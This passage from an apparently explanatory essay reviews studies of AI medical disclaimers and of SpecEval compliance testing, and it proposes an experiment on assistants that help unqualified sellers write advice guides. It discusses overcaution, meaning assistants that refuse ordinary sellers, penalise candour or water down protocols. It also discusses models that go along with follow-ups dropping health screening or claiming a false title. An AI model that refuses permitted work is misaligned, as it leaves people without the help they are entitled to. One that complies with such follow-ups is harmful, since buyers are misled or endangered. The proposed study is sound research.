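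AI models have mostly stopped adding disclaimers to ordinary medical answers. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou found that 26.3 per cent of models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, compared with 0.97 per cent in 2025. This may matter less than it appears to, because general disclaimers seem to do little to change what people believe. But a seller who copies an answer into a guide is now less likely to copy a warning with it.

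*SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, tested models against their makers' published rules. The researchers divided each company's specification into separate statements about behaviour and generated prompts to test each one. They used models, including the company's own, to judge whether the answers complied. A company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules when the company's own model is the judge.

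In a test of 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements, compliance differed by up to 20 per cent between companies. A model can therefore fall well short of its maker's published rules. The method may miss mistakes that the judge shares with the tested model. The gaps are also weak evidence of which company is safest for buyers, since a company with vague rules can comply more easily than one with demanding rules.

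### A test with buyers in it

Nobody seems to have published a test of requests like A, B and C, in which an apparently sincere person without qualifications wants to sell advice to others. The existing studies test whether a model will answer a patient, tell an obvious lie or follow a company's rules in general. They don't show how often today's assistants write the lifter's programme safely, or whether they would give the diabetes coach a fasting timetable.

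A good test would vary four things.

- The field would be strength training, investing or type 2 diabetes.
- The seller would say nothing about credentials, admit to having none, or claim to have one.
- The seller would want either a guide for everyone or a reply to one client.
- The sales page would contain a plain description, a promised result with no records behind it, or invented customer reviews.

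These options make 54 combinations. With 24 wordings of each, researchers would send every assistant 1,296 requests, 432 for each of the three statements about credentials. If the answers are independent, researchers would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if, for example, 50 per cent of sellers making one statement got a usable draft and 60 per cent of those making another did.

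Specialists who don't know which assistant wrote an answer would give it two scores, one for how much it helps a seller with an honest business and one for the danger to buyers, including unsafe instructions, missing warnings and false claims. An assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score for safety and zero for help, so readers could see how much help sellers lost because of its caution. An assistant that replaced the protocol with a vague essay would also lose marks for help, unless it told the seller what it had left out.

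Comparing silent and candid sellers would show whether assistants in practice penalise people for admitting that they have no certificate. The researchers could also have each seller send a second message, such as "cut the health questions, they put people off" or "just call me a coach". Many sellers will probably make such requests, and a model that writes a careful first draft may still comply with them.

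When one assistant refused, the researchers could send the same request to other assistants and have specialists score the responses. The earlier calculation for request A assumed that guides published after a refusal injure four times as many buyers as careful ones. This experiment would show whether the substitutes are worse, though it wouldn't measure injuries.

AI companies could sample real conversations, with users' identities removed, and publish how often people ask for help selling advice, in which fields, and how many of them mention a qualification. Outsiders can't get these figures from an experiment.
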